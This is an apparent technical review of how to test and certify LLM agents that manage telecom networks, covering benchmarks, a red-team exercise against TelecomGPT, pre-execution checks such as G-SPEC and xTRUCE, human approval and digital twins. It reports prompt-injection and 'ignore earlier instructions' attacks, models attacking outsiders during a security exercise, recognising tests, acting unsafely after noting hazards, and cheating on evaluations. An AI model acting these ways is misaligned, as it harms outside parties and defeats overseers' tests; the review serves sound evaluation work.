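A program can check whether a connection works but cannot easily judge a written explanation, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Tseng and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, which had identified only 22% of causes when it took the NIKA test itself. Marking is easier because the judge has the correct answer and a list of points to look for. It can still misread an answer, so engineers should mark a sample of the answers and measure how often they disagree with the judge.

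*Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN* (Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) depended much more on the judge's opinion. Its five cooperating agents plan, coordinate, allocate radio resources, write code and analyse the result. Each agent could have one of three personas, which are instructions about its priorities and style. The researchers tested all 243 combinations on two tasks, saving energy and balancing load in a radio network, for a total of 486 configurations.

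Compared with the default personas, a "Strategist" coordinator improved its average score by 13.9%, while a "CreativeThinker" planner lowered its score by 14.3%. These figures sound like changes in how well the network ran, but they mostly reflect the quality of the plans and how closely each agent followed its persona. The planner's result averages three changes:

- It lost 11.5 points on the goals set for its persona.
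- It lost 32 points on its persona's guidelines, which cover writing style, staying in character and ethical conduct such as admitting uncertainty.
- It gained half a point on behaviour, which here mainly means code quality.

Most of the planner's decline therefore came from not following its guidelines. Each persona also had its own goals and guidelines, so a lower score might mean that a persona was harder to follow, not that the plan was worse. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, acted as all five agents and also judged their goals and guidelines. If it lacked some knowledge of radio networks, it could have made a mistake as an agent and missed the same mistake as a judge.

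Software tools assessed the code more directly, partly by running it in an isolated test environment. Over three rounds of revision, the score for formal checks such as error handling rose from 57 to 94 out of 100, but the score for how the code behaved when it ran stayed at 59. Although the study is titled as a safety assessment, Nezami and colleagues did not measure whether the code would drop calls or overload a base station in a running network, so the scores are not evidence of whether the code would harm users.

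The study is more useful as a warning about side effects. Changing one agent's persona changed the other agents' scores. Giving the resource allocator an "EfficiencyMaximizer" persona, for instance, raised its own score by 11.3% but lowered the others' scores by 1.25% on average. That effect is small and the measurements are weak, but it suggests that an operator who rewrites one agent's instructions should retest the whole group.

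### Telecoms exams and leaked questions

GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, publishes tests of what language models know about telecommunications. When GSMA launched the first version, it reported that GPT-4 scored below 75% on a set of telecoms questions. GSMA (2025) released version 2.0 in October 2025. Khalifa University's *6G Research Centre* (2025), a partner in the project, lists five skills that version 2.0 covers: answering questions, interpreting standards, doing telecoms mathematics, troubleshooting, and turning an operator's intention into a configuration.

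The configuration test, TeleYAML, most closely resembles the work of an agent with write access of these tests. GSMA found that every model did poorly on it, including the most advanced general-purpose ones. A version of Google's Gemma model that AT&T had further trained on telecoms material ranked first in troubleshooting.

Scores on the public leaderboard have since risen quickly. In January 2026, GPT-OSS-20B scored 78% on general questions and 38% on troubleshooting, according to the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. The troubleshooting test had only 100 items, so that score has a margin of error of almost ten points either way. Later that year, Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026) reported an average of 89.6% for TelecomGPT-R1, the highest at its launch. GSMA's *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* puts AT&T's newer model first and notes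 that the top three models are all adapted to telecoms.

A high average may hide a low score on the skill that matters most for an agent. Converge Digest's *GSMA launches Open Telco AI* describes a leaderboard of seven tests. Most of the original five measure knowledge or calculation. The January dataset had no column for TeleYAML, so it did not show how well a model configured anything.

Public tests can also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers may repeat them without being able to solve new questions. Khalifa University helped create GSMA's tests and also built TelecomGPT-R1, which then topped the leaderboard. This isn't evidence that the university trained its model on the answers, but a certifier should use questions that no supplier has seen.

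Generating new tasks, as Zhou and colleagues do, prevents a model from memorising the answers but not from learning what the generator tends to produce. They trained a small model, Qwen-7B, on 2,000 generated data-centre tasks of mixed difficulty, and it got more than 96% of new tasks right at every level. A version trained only on medium tasks got all the new medium ones right but failed on the hard ones. A supplier could likewise train its agent on generated tasks before a certification test. The agent would gain a real skill, but that skill might not extend to faults the generator never creates.

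### Tricking the model

GSMA and Khalifa University also held a red-team exercise at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in 2025. Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* describes how about 40 participants tried to make TelecomGPT, an earlier model from the university, agree with false statements. The 25 prompts included claims that 6G was already in commercial use and that 5G signals could not pass through glass.

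Many of the participants' attempts succeeded. Some participants claimed to be the model's developer and told it to ignore its earlier instructions. Others phrased a false claim in correct technical language or stated it in absolute terms. Bariah warns that an engineer who trusted a false answer about radio frequencies might misconfigure a live network. She recommends checking facts against reliable documents, filtering out known tricks and repeating the exercise every quarter.

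The published results group successful attacks by type. False history, for example, accounted for 20.5% of them and claims of authority for 2.5%. The results omit the number of attempts, so nobody can work out how often the model resisted. Claims of authority may have a low share because they rarely worked or because few people tried them. Bariah describes such phrases as powerful, which suggests that few people tried them or that the organisers counted many of those attacks under other types.

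The exercise tested only what the model would say. A red team for a network agent would have to record which commands the agent sent after reading planted instructions. The team should also report every attempt, including the failed ones. Even then, the success rate would cover only the attacks this team thought of, and a real attacker would keep using whichever one worked. An agent should fail certification if any attack reliably makes it disable emergency calls, however many other attacks fail.

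### Testing for the next failure

A test used by power-grid researchers could expose an agent that fills standby routes. In 2019 RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants write software that operates a simulated grid, for example by switching lines or changing the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. The score includes the cost of blackouts, so a program cannot make up for a blackout just by running the grid efficiently the rest of the time.

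In one of the 2020 contests, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines at unexpected moments. To do well, a program had to keep every line within its limit normally and leave enough spare capacity to cope with losing one. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so the results are limited evidence about LLM agents, but the same test would work for any agent.

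A telecoms version could ask an agent to fix the congested link, wait until it reported success, and then cut the third link, whose standby route the agent had used. The overload would appear at once. The tester could then restore the link and cut each of the others in turn. This would show whether the network could still survive the loss of any one link after the agent's change, which checking only the final state would not.

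## Controlled experiments: checks placed between the agent and the network

An operator that cannot predict what its agent will propose can still control which proposals reach the network by passing each one to a pre-execution check, a separate program that either carries out the proposal or refuses it. The check can be ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same proposal and network data. An assessor can read that code, and tests of its rules stay valid when a supplier replaces the language model.

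A certificate could then cover the check instead of the agent. It might certify that no reroute will overload a standby link, however badly the agent reasons. But that would be true only if the check included a rule about standby links and its data matched the real network.

### How G-SPEC tests a plan

Vijay and Ethiraj (2025), in *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, describe a check for the core of a 5G network. It relies on a graph, a map of the network stored as data. Each node is a part of the network, such as a base station or one of the core's programs. The graph records which nodes connect and when data about each node last arrived. The test network had 450 nodes and 1,200 connections.

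1. An engineer states a goal, such as restoring the speed of a service, and G-SPEC extracts the relevant part of the graph.
2. The agent reads this extract and writes a plan, which is a list of commands. It uses TSLAM-4B, a small language model trained for telecoms.
3. G-SPEC applies the first command to a copy of the graph. Nothing changes on the real network yet.
4. It tests the copy against 88 rules, of which 47 cover what may connect to what, 23 cover capacity and similar resources, and 18 cover the status of each part. It also confirms that everything the command refers to exists.
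5. It applies the next command to the same copy and tests again, so each test includes the effects of the earlier commands.
6. If any command fails, G-SPEC rejects the whole plan and gives the reason. Otherwise it carries out the commands in order and logs them.

G-SPEC rejects the whole plan because running only part of it can do more harm than running none of it. If a plan closes one route and then opens another, running only the first command cuts off the traffic.

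G-SPEC does not act on data more than 15 seconds old, because the graph can lag behind the network. This check detects when updates have stopped arriving, but not when the network has changed since the last update. If the data are ten seconds old and a link failed five seconds ago, a plan that uses the link can still pass. Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge this gap and rely on lower-level protections in the radio network to cover it.

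The other limit rejects any plan that changes the capacity of a network slice by more than 20% in one step. (A slice is a virtual network with its own performance guarantees.) The limit would stop a confused or hijacked agent from shutting down a slice with a single plan, but not from shrinking it gradually, since four successive cuts of 20% leave 41% of the original capacity. The limit could also block a large increase that the emergency services needed during a disaster, so an operator would need a safe way to lift it.

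Another weakness is in the last step, where G-SPEC updates its graph after each real command with the simulated result instead of a measurement. If the command fails on the equipment, the graph will show a nonexistent route until new data correct the error.

In the paper's rerouting example, the check confirms that the new path has enough capacity. The reroute in the congested-link example would pass this check, because the second route would carry 85 of its 100 gigabits. An engineer could catch the hidden error by adding a rule that a route's own traffic plus the traffic it protects must not exceed its capacity. The total would be 85 + 25 = 110 gigabits, so G-SPEC would reject the plan.

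### The base station that was no longer there

In one scenario, the agent correctly identified congestion but ordered traffic to be moved to a base station that was no longer in service. The command was well formed, so a syntax check would have passed it and the traffic would have been lost. G-SPEC looked up the station in its graph, found no active entry and blocked the command.

A program can easily catch this mistake with one lookup, but only if somebody has recorded the station's removal. The agent plans from the same graph, so an outdated entry would mislead it too. Querying the station directly would provide independent evidence, and Vijay and Ethiraj propose such live queries as future work.

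### What the zero violations cover

The evaluation used 500 synthetic scenarios on a simulated 5G core, covering congestion, failed links, missed performance guarantees and inconsistent network states. The comparison model was GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

| Result | GPT-4 unaided | GPT-4 with telecoms training | G-SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 82.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Hallucinations, such as references to equipment that does not exist | 14.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
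| Safety violations | 8.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

The check added 142 milliseconds to the roughly two seconds that the model took to respond. On a synthetic network of 100,000 nodes it took 314 milliseconds, because it examined only an extract of about 48 nodes around the proposed change. That is fast enough for reroutes but not for the radio scheduler, which decides within a millisecond. If the extract left out the link that the route protects, a rule about standby capacity would not detect the problem.

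After 500 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the 3/n rule. At 200 changes a day, that would be more than one violation a day. The paper reports the rate as 0.0% plus or minus 0.0, which implies far more certainty than 500 trials can give. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 scenarios without a violation, which one copy of the system could plan and check in about eight days at 2.24 seconds each.

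Even the 0.6% covers only plans that break G-SPEC's own rules, because that is how the experiment defines a violation. A program that rejects every such plan will always score zero if its code works. The result is therefore evidence that the code works, but it does not measure harms that the rules leave out. Vijay and Ethiraj accept that new kinds of failure outside the rules would lower the score. GPT-4's 8.2% is more informative because it shows how often an unchecked agent broke rules that engineers already knew how to write.

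Vijay and Ethiraj removed each part of the system in turn to see what it contributed. Without TSLAM-4B, violations rose to 2.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because the graph and the rules should have blocked violations whichever model wrote the plans. The reported checking time of 138 milliseconds suggests that the check was running. But the other scores in that row of the table are identical to those of the GPT-4 version with telecoms training, so the row may describe that model without any check. An assessor would need to know whether the check was running, because the case for certifying a check depends on it working with any model.

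Both authors work for NetoAI, the company that makes TSLAM-4B. They have published the model and say the rules and a reference version of the check are also available, so an outside laboratory could repeat the experiment. The laboratory should first write its own definition of harm, including harms that no G-SPEC rule covers.

### Choosing a safe action instead of refusing a bad one

Rejecting a plan does nothing for callers on a failing link. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, designed a program for base stations that always issues some action. The agents cannot send it commands. They submit targets, such as a data rate or a cap on energy use, and the program sorts everything it has to consider into three layers:

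- physical limits, such as the transmitter's maximum power
- the operator's rules, such as a minimum data rate for protected users
- the agents' targets.

The program never violates the first two layers. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one that comes closest to the targets, starting with the highest-priority target. If the calculation takes too long, the program uses an action it has already verified.

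Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted the agents' targets and compared xTRUCE with two simpler methods in a simulation of four cells and 20 users. The first method carried out the requests directly and broke a physical limit in at least 85% of control periods. The second trimmed the requests to fit the physical limits and never broke one, but it left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65% to 92% of periods. xTRUCE broke no physical limits and never left a protected user below the guaranteed rate. The trimming results show that a check can enforce all of its own rules and still leave customers without the service they were promised.

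The team repeated the test over the air, with one indoor cell and four commercial 5G modules, and again found no violations. The timing record covers 540 control periods of a tenth of a second, or less than a minute of operation. The calculation ran late in 10.7% of them, and the program fell back on a verified action each time. These runs used scripted agents with injected errors, and live language models took part only in the simulations. The program's guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the agents request, which makes the absence of live models less of a weakness. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) goes further in this respect and describes a language model connected to a live cell, though with only two 5G modules as the cell's users.

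The guarantee assumes that at least one acceptable action always exists. Xia and colleagues excluded simulated conditions in which the protected users' minimum rates could not be met. In a serious outage, it may be impossible to satisfy every rule, and the proof does not cover that case. An operator would have to decide beforehand which rule to relax first.

Agents also did better when the program explained its decisions. With live models from OpenAI and Anthropic, targets went unmet in about 80% of rounds when the program answered only yes or no, and in 24% to 29% when it reported the shortfall and the limit responsible. In xTRUCE, an agent can retry safely because the hard limits apply to every action. But with a check like G-SPEC, each retry gives the agent another chance to find a harmful plan that the rules do not cover, so an operator should limit the number of attempts and log them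 all.

### Letting the model tune a controller

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, at the French research institute EURECOM, tested their design in which the model adjusts only K, which sets how strongly a conventional controller reacts. The controller had to keep a service at 20 megabits per second while signal quality varied as recorded on 78 vehicle journeys. The table gives the typical error (root mean square).

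| Method | Error (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 |
| Controller with a poor K | 12.0 |
| Controller with a K tuned by hand | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o adjusting K | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) adjusting K | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) adjusting K | 21.7 |

GPT-4o only matched an engineer's tuning, so the benefit is that nobody has to retune the controller by hand. A small model did equally well and answered in 82 milliseconds. But the worst pairing did much worse than the badly tuned controller on its own. Adding a conventional algorithm does not make a system safe if the model can still choose a harmful setting. The published instructions specify a K between 0.5 and 1.5, and a line of ordinary code could enforce that range.

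These figures come from a single-cell testbed running real 5G software. A program applied the recorded signal quality, and the paper names no radio hardware. The results are therefore stronger evidence than a purely mathematical simulation would provide, but they are not measurements of phones moving between real base stations.

In a second experiment, agents for different customers negotiated a shared data rate. An optimiser first calculated a range that probably contained the best compromise, and the researchers added this range to each agent's instructions. GPT-4o's average error fell from 9.0 to 0.6 megabits per second, compared with 0.9 for a well-tuned optimiser alone. However, nothing enforced the range. In a published example, the suggested range was 55 to 65, but the two customers' agents opened with offers of 50 and 75, both of which a pre-execution check would have blocked.

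*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) sets out what a stability proof for this kind of design would need. The controller must be stable by itself, and the model's error must stay within a known limit with a known probability. The disturbance to the system is then limited too. In the EURECOM controller, for example, if the model sets K too high by 0.5 when the service is 10 megabits short of its target, the controller adds five percentage points too much radio capacity. Du and Chan offer these conditions as a template and call the lack of actual stability proofs the field's central open problem. Someone would still have to measure how often the model's error exceeds the limit, unless code prevents larger errors.

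### Asking an engineer

An engineer who approves each change is also a check, and can use knowledge missing from the data. Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) make this case in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, a working draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. They point out that a well-formed command can still be unsafe if the agent used old data, misread a local policy or ignored planned maintenance. An engineer may also know that one customer has a special agreement, or that a colleague is about to replace a router.

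Under their design, software first checks the command's format and the agent's permissions. The engineer then sees the proposal with its supporting data, a confidence score, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. The engineer can approve, change, reject or defer it, and people make the final decision on high-impact changes. The engineer also receives the agent's written reasoning. This is weak audit evidence because, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

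Cui and colleagues want the review to be more than a formality, but they leave open how to achieve that under time pressure. They also call automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily, an unsolved problem. They measure neither problem. Linda Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, in which some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

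People also struggle when too much information arrives at once. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. An agent that condenses a flood of alarms into one proposal could help a great deal. But an engineer without time to read the alarms couldn't check whether the agent had read them correctly.

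The reviewing engineer's workload is a problem even on a quiet day. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the engineer sees a harmful one about every five days, and few people stay alert while approving roughly a thousand good ones in between.

An operator can measure how often its engineers catch bad proposals by adding known bad ones to the queue and blocking their execution. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons. Engineers would have to catch about 300 of these test proposals in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100, which would take ten months at one a day. Without such a test, anyone who bases a safety case on human approval has to assume the miss rate, which is the most important number in it.

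### The case for formal checks without routine approval

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* takes the opposite view. It argues that the main obstacle to full autonomy is the gap between an operator's broad goals and the detailed settings that implement them. Engineers now translate those goals by hand while swamped by cryptic log messages from many suppliers' equipment. The paper proposes that language models run the network, with software checking each proposed action against formal rules and telecoms standards and then testing it on a digital twin. Some of the proposed control loops run in less than a second, too fast for a person to approve each action.

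The paper's own experiment shows that language models can be overloaded too. When the researchers put all the raw logs from a test of radio equipment into the agent's input, it got every answer wrong. It became accurate when it could retrieve the data it needed. Sorting the data into a standard telecoms format beforehand reduced the amount of text it processed by about 81%. An operator that replaces overloaded engineers with an agent therefore still has to filter the alarms, and a mistake in the filter could hide a fault from the agent.

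The paper also concedes that such agents will remain too vulnerable for real use without provable limits on what they can do. Its example is a planted log message containing an instruction to give one device the maximum bandwidth. A rule-based check would not act on the planted text, because it examines only the proposed change. It would still let a hijacked agent make any change the rules allow.

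The two sides agree that software should test every proposal, but they disagree on whether rules can replace an engineer's knowledge. The answer depends on the type of change. A program can add up the traffic on a standby route faster and more reliably than a tired engineer. It can also account for planned maintenance if staff enter it in a calendar the program can read. Rules cannot capture unwritten knowledge or the judgement of which customers should lose service when there is not enough capacity for everyone.

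An operator could therefore let the check decide routine reroutes and send an engineer the changes that affect emergency calls or fall outside the rules. The engineer would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. The safety case would also have to cover the rule that sorts the changes, because no engineer would see a dangerous change that the software labeled as routine.

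## Simulators and digital twins against the live network

Most of the experiments so far ran on stand-ins for a live network. Zhou and colleagues used a single emulated router for their repair tasks, G-SPEC's core existed only in software, and the over-the-air part of the xTRUCE test used one indoor cell. A national operator runs many thousands of devices from several suppliers. Its network serves real customers, and its engineers have their own ways of working around old faults. An assessor has to judge how much of a good test result would hold on such a network.

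### Six places to test an agent

The table lists the main test environments from the least to the most realistic.

| Environment | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static question set | The description of a problem and its accepted answer | Everything that happens after the agent acts | Very little |
| Software emulator | How networking software responds to commands | Real traffic, ageing hardware, often the suppliers' own software | Little per run, and many copies can run at once |
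| Digital twin | One operator's layout, settings and recent traffic | Whatever its builders did not measure or model | A lot to build, then constant upkeep |
| Hardware in the loop | Real devices, with their timing and software faults | Cascades through equipment outside the laboratory | Costly equipment that runs only in real time |
| Isolated test network | A complete chain of real equipment, and engineers' habits if they take part | Customers, full size, years of accumulated changes | Its own site, equipment and staff |
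| Live network | Everything, but only the faults that happen to occur | Rare faults, for years at a time | Little to run, but a mistake can cut off customers |

Static question sets can overstate an agent's ability. Zhou and colleagues list correctness scores of 94% and 100% for two earlier sets, against 44% for their own tasks, which run in emulators. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the emulator. But a question set cannot show whether an agent would cut a working connection before reaching the right answer.

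Emulators vary in how much real software they run. CrystalNet, which Hongqiang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2017, runs vendors' own device software with the configurations from Microsoft's production network. The team traced just over a third of that network's serious incidents to software bugs. An emulator that runs generic routing software will miss bugs specific to one vendor's software, and no emulator reproduces a worn-out optical part.

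Trials on real hardware are slow. If each takes ten minutes, including the time to reset the equipment, one laboratory rig completes 144 a day. It would need nearly six years to complete the 300,000 clean trials that support a limit of one harmful change in 100,000. Operators can therefore use hardware to check a sample of the emulator's results, but it is too slow to establish a low failure rate directly.

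Engineers can run experiments on an isolated test network that would be too dangerous on a network serving customers. Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has its own power grid, with 61 miles of high-voltage line. In 2007 its engineers deliberately destroyed a large diesel generator there by switching its connection to the grid at the wrong moments.

The test environment also has to be actually isolated from the live network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which the agents had access to the open internet and some of them acted against real people and organisations. A telecommunications laboratory could have the same problem if it had a forgotten link to the live core or shared a management password with it.

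### Building and checking a twin

An operator can build a twin of its network in five steps:

1. It collects an inventory of the equipment and links, with the current settings of each device.
2. It adds measurements of traffic, faults and, for a radio network, signal strength.
3. It chooses a model of behaviour, such as how routers pick paths or how buildings weaken a signal.
4. It calibrates the model, which means adjusting the values nobody can measure directly until the twin's output matches the measurements.
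5. It feeds in new data continuously, so that the twin follows the network as it changes.

The operator can then check the twin against history by loading the network's state from just before a past change, applying the change to the twin, and comparing the forecast with what the real network did next. If the twin forecasts 85 gigabits per second on the second route and the operator measured 88, the error is 3 gigabits per second. The operator should repeat this for hundreds of changes that it did not use to calibrate the twin, because a twin can match the data it was tuned on and still forecast other changes badly.

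The operator should report the twin's errors separately for quiet hours, busy hours and major faults, along with the worst cases. Most changes happen in quiet conditions, when forecasting is easy, so a single average would hide how large the errors are during busy hours and faults. The operator should also count the harmful changes the twin missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

These errors determine how much spare capacity the agent has to leave. If 95% of the twin's load forecasts are within six gigabits of the measured value, a forecast of 96 gigabits on a 100-gigabit link is too close to the limit to count as safe.

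History is an imperfect test for an agent, though. Engineers chose the past changes and avoided those they thought dangerous, so the record contains few harmful changes and perhaps none of the odd ones that only an agent would propose. Also, if an engineer noticed a link filling up after a change and moved some traffic by hand, the measurements show the combined effect of both actions, and a correct forecast for the change alone will look wrong.

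A NERC standard requires the organisations that plan the North American power grid to compare their models with its actual behaviour at least once every two years. A telephone network changes every day, so its digital twin would need to be checked far more often, and again after every major upgrade.

### How large the gap is

The grid planners' rule reflects their experience with the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off about 7.5 million customers in western North America. When Dmitry Kosterev and colleagues later replayed the event in the standard computer model, the power swings died away, whereas on the real grid they had grown until the system broke apart. Planners had been using that model to decide how much power the lines could safely carry.

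In one test on a radio network, calibration removed only a small part of the digital twin's error. *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) compares a twin of a university campus in Lincoln, Nebraska, with signal measurements taken on a drive around the campus. Adjusting the electrical properties of the building materials in the twin reduced the mean squared error by 9%, from 125 to 114. The typical error, which is the square root of that figure, fell only from 11.2 to 10.7. If those errors are in decibels, the usual unit for signal strength, the calibrated twin was still typically wrong by a factor of nearly 12 in power.

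According to the paper, the error cannot reach zero because building materials are only one of its causes. Others include simplifications in the simulator, the model of how radio waves travel, and noise in the circuits. Calibration took about 200 steps of five seconds each, or 17 minutes on the researchers' equipment.

*oneTwin* (2026) describes a later, faster and more accurate twin that uses measurements from a public cellular network and updates in 0.98 seconds. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the gap between twin and network by 36% in conditions like those in its training data and by 57% in unfamiliar ones. The earlier methods may have been much worse in unfamiliar conditions, so the new twin could still be less accurate there despite the larger improvement. An assessor would need to know the remaining error in each case, in units that matter to a caller.

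Some studies deliberately create the gap between the twin and the live network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tests a program that uses a twin to settle conflicts between xApps, which are small control programs for base stations. The "live" network and the twin are the same simulation, except that the twin assumes a wrong transmit power for the neighbouring cells. The researchers can set that error exactly and see how the program performs as the error grows. This is a sound way to test a safeguard against an outdated twin, but it doesn't show how wrong a twin of a real network would be.

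The best evidence about control software comes from streamed video. In a trial published in 2020, Francis Yan and colleagues at Stanford University randomly assigned 63,508 viewers to programs that adjust picture quality to match connection speed. The viewers watched 38.6 years of video. Machine-learning programs that had done well in simulators and emulators struggled to beat a simple rule on the live internet. The team's own program did well when trained on live data, but a version trained in an emulator did badly with real viewers, whose connections varied far more than the emulated ones.

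Yan's team tested older controllers that each learned one numerical task, so the result may not carry over fully to LLM agents. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* argues that it would not. According to the paper, narrow models trained on historical or simulated data fail badly when they meet a new hardware fault or an unusual crowd, because they cannot look for an explanation. A language model can read the equipment manual or run another test. This is an advantage, but an agent that learns about the network from an inaccurate twin can still choose a harmful change. None of these studies ran an LLM agent on a twin and then on the network it copies, so the size of the gap for such agents is unknown.

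Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, recommend calibrating a twin on real measurements and then allowing for the error that remains. One of the methods they review, prediction-powered inference, uses a small amount of real data to correct a large amount of simulated data. They apply it to training, but an assessor could use the same idea on a test result:

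corrected harm rate = harm rate on the twin + (real harm rate − twin's harm rate for the same real changes)

Suppose the twin forecasts harm from 0.1% of an agent's simulated changes. Of 3,000 changes the agent made on the live network, the twin forecast that three would cause harm, but six did. The correction is therefore 0.1 percentage points, which raises the estimated rate to 0.2%. With so few harmful changes, the true correction could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2 points. That may be precise enough to compare two agents, but it is far too imprecise to support a limit of one harmful change in 100,000.

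### One missed change in twenty

Digital twins are usually least accurate in rare conditions such as storms, because their builders have little storm data for calibration and the links that carry measurements may fail in the same storm. A twin that detects 95% of harmful changes overall may therefore miss more than one in twenty during a storm.

In the table, an agent proposes 100,000 changes, of which 1% are harmful. Only 2% of the changes happen when several links are down at once.

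| State of the network | Changes | Harmful | Recognised by the twin | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98,000 | 940 | 935 | 5 |
| Several links down | 2,000 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

The twin detects 99.5% of the harmful changes in normal conditions but only 25% when several links are down. If the agent makes 200 changes a day, the table covers 500 days. The twin then misses one harmful change about every 98 days in normal conditions, but four or five a day during the ten days with several links down, when the network has the least spare capacity to absorb them.

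An assessor who knows only the 95% figure might raise the twin's count of harmful changes by about 5% to allow for the ones it missed. For the bad days, the assessor would need to multiply the count by four.

The operator would also struggle to discover the problem from its own records. If it tested the twin on 100 confirmed harmful changes and the twin recognised 95, the true overall rate would probably lie between 89% and 98%. Only about six of the 100 would come from the bad days. The twin could recognise just one or two of those six and the overall average would hide it, and six cases are too few to measure the bad-day rate well. Engineers can add invented storm faults to the test, but the twin may be wrong about those too.

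### Whether the agent behaves the same way in a test

Even tests on a perfect twin would leave doubt about the agent, because a language model's behaviour can depend on how it receives a task. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on the same eleven laboratory and household tasks in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a robot arm in a simulator. Each request was harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous. One task was to put items that needed cooling into a fridge, but one of the items was a culture of *Salmonella* bacteria that did not belong there. The reroute that fills a standby link is likewise a reasonable instruction made dangerous by its surroundings.

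Across all six models, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the closed models showed no measurable change. In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard and then acted anyway, often after the operator insisted. An operator that wants to run a downloadable model on its own computers therefore shouldn't rely on a safety test made up only of questions. Alt's most realistic setting was a simulator, so the experiment does not measure what would change with a real robot.

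A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this at AISI in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during a security exercise. They put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

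The newer Claude models may have improved because they are safer or because they are better at recognizing tests. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its conduct, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that better training may have contributed.

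More recent figures do not settle the matter. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which look for internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. Such signs were connected to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

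A model's suspicions can bias a test in either direction. If the model suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better than it would in service, and the test will underestimate the danger. The test may instead overestimate the danger if the model believes that the people and equipment around it are simulated, because it may then do things it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it attempted the attack in 32%.

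An agent's belief that it is in a simulation becomes dangerous if the agent still holds it on the live network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a Claude model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Operators should remove any such instruction when they copy an agent from the laboratory to the live network.

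Test designers can make models less likely to recognize a test. Alt placed one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one, because models that met the hazard immediately had often suspected a test. In November 2025 AISI reported that a more realistic imitation of a company's computer system had substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. Yet in a later AISI study, every model examined could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to.

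A network operator's digital twin can give the agent real device names, real alarm logs and last week's traffic, so until the agent acts, its input could be identical to what it would receive in service. After the first command, the twin simulates the network's responses, and the agent might recognise the test if an answer arrives too quickly or a link behaves too smoothly.

### Cheating on the task

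An agent that recognises a test may also exploit it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In a network test, an agent might clear a congestion alarm by raising its threshold. A program that only checked for alarms would count this as a repair, and busy control room operators might do the same.

The rates differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's published results with four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

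| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
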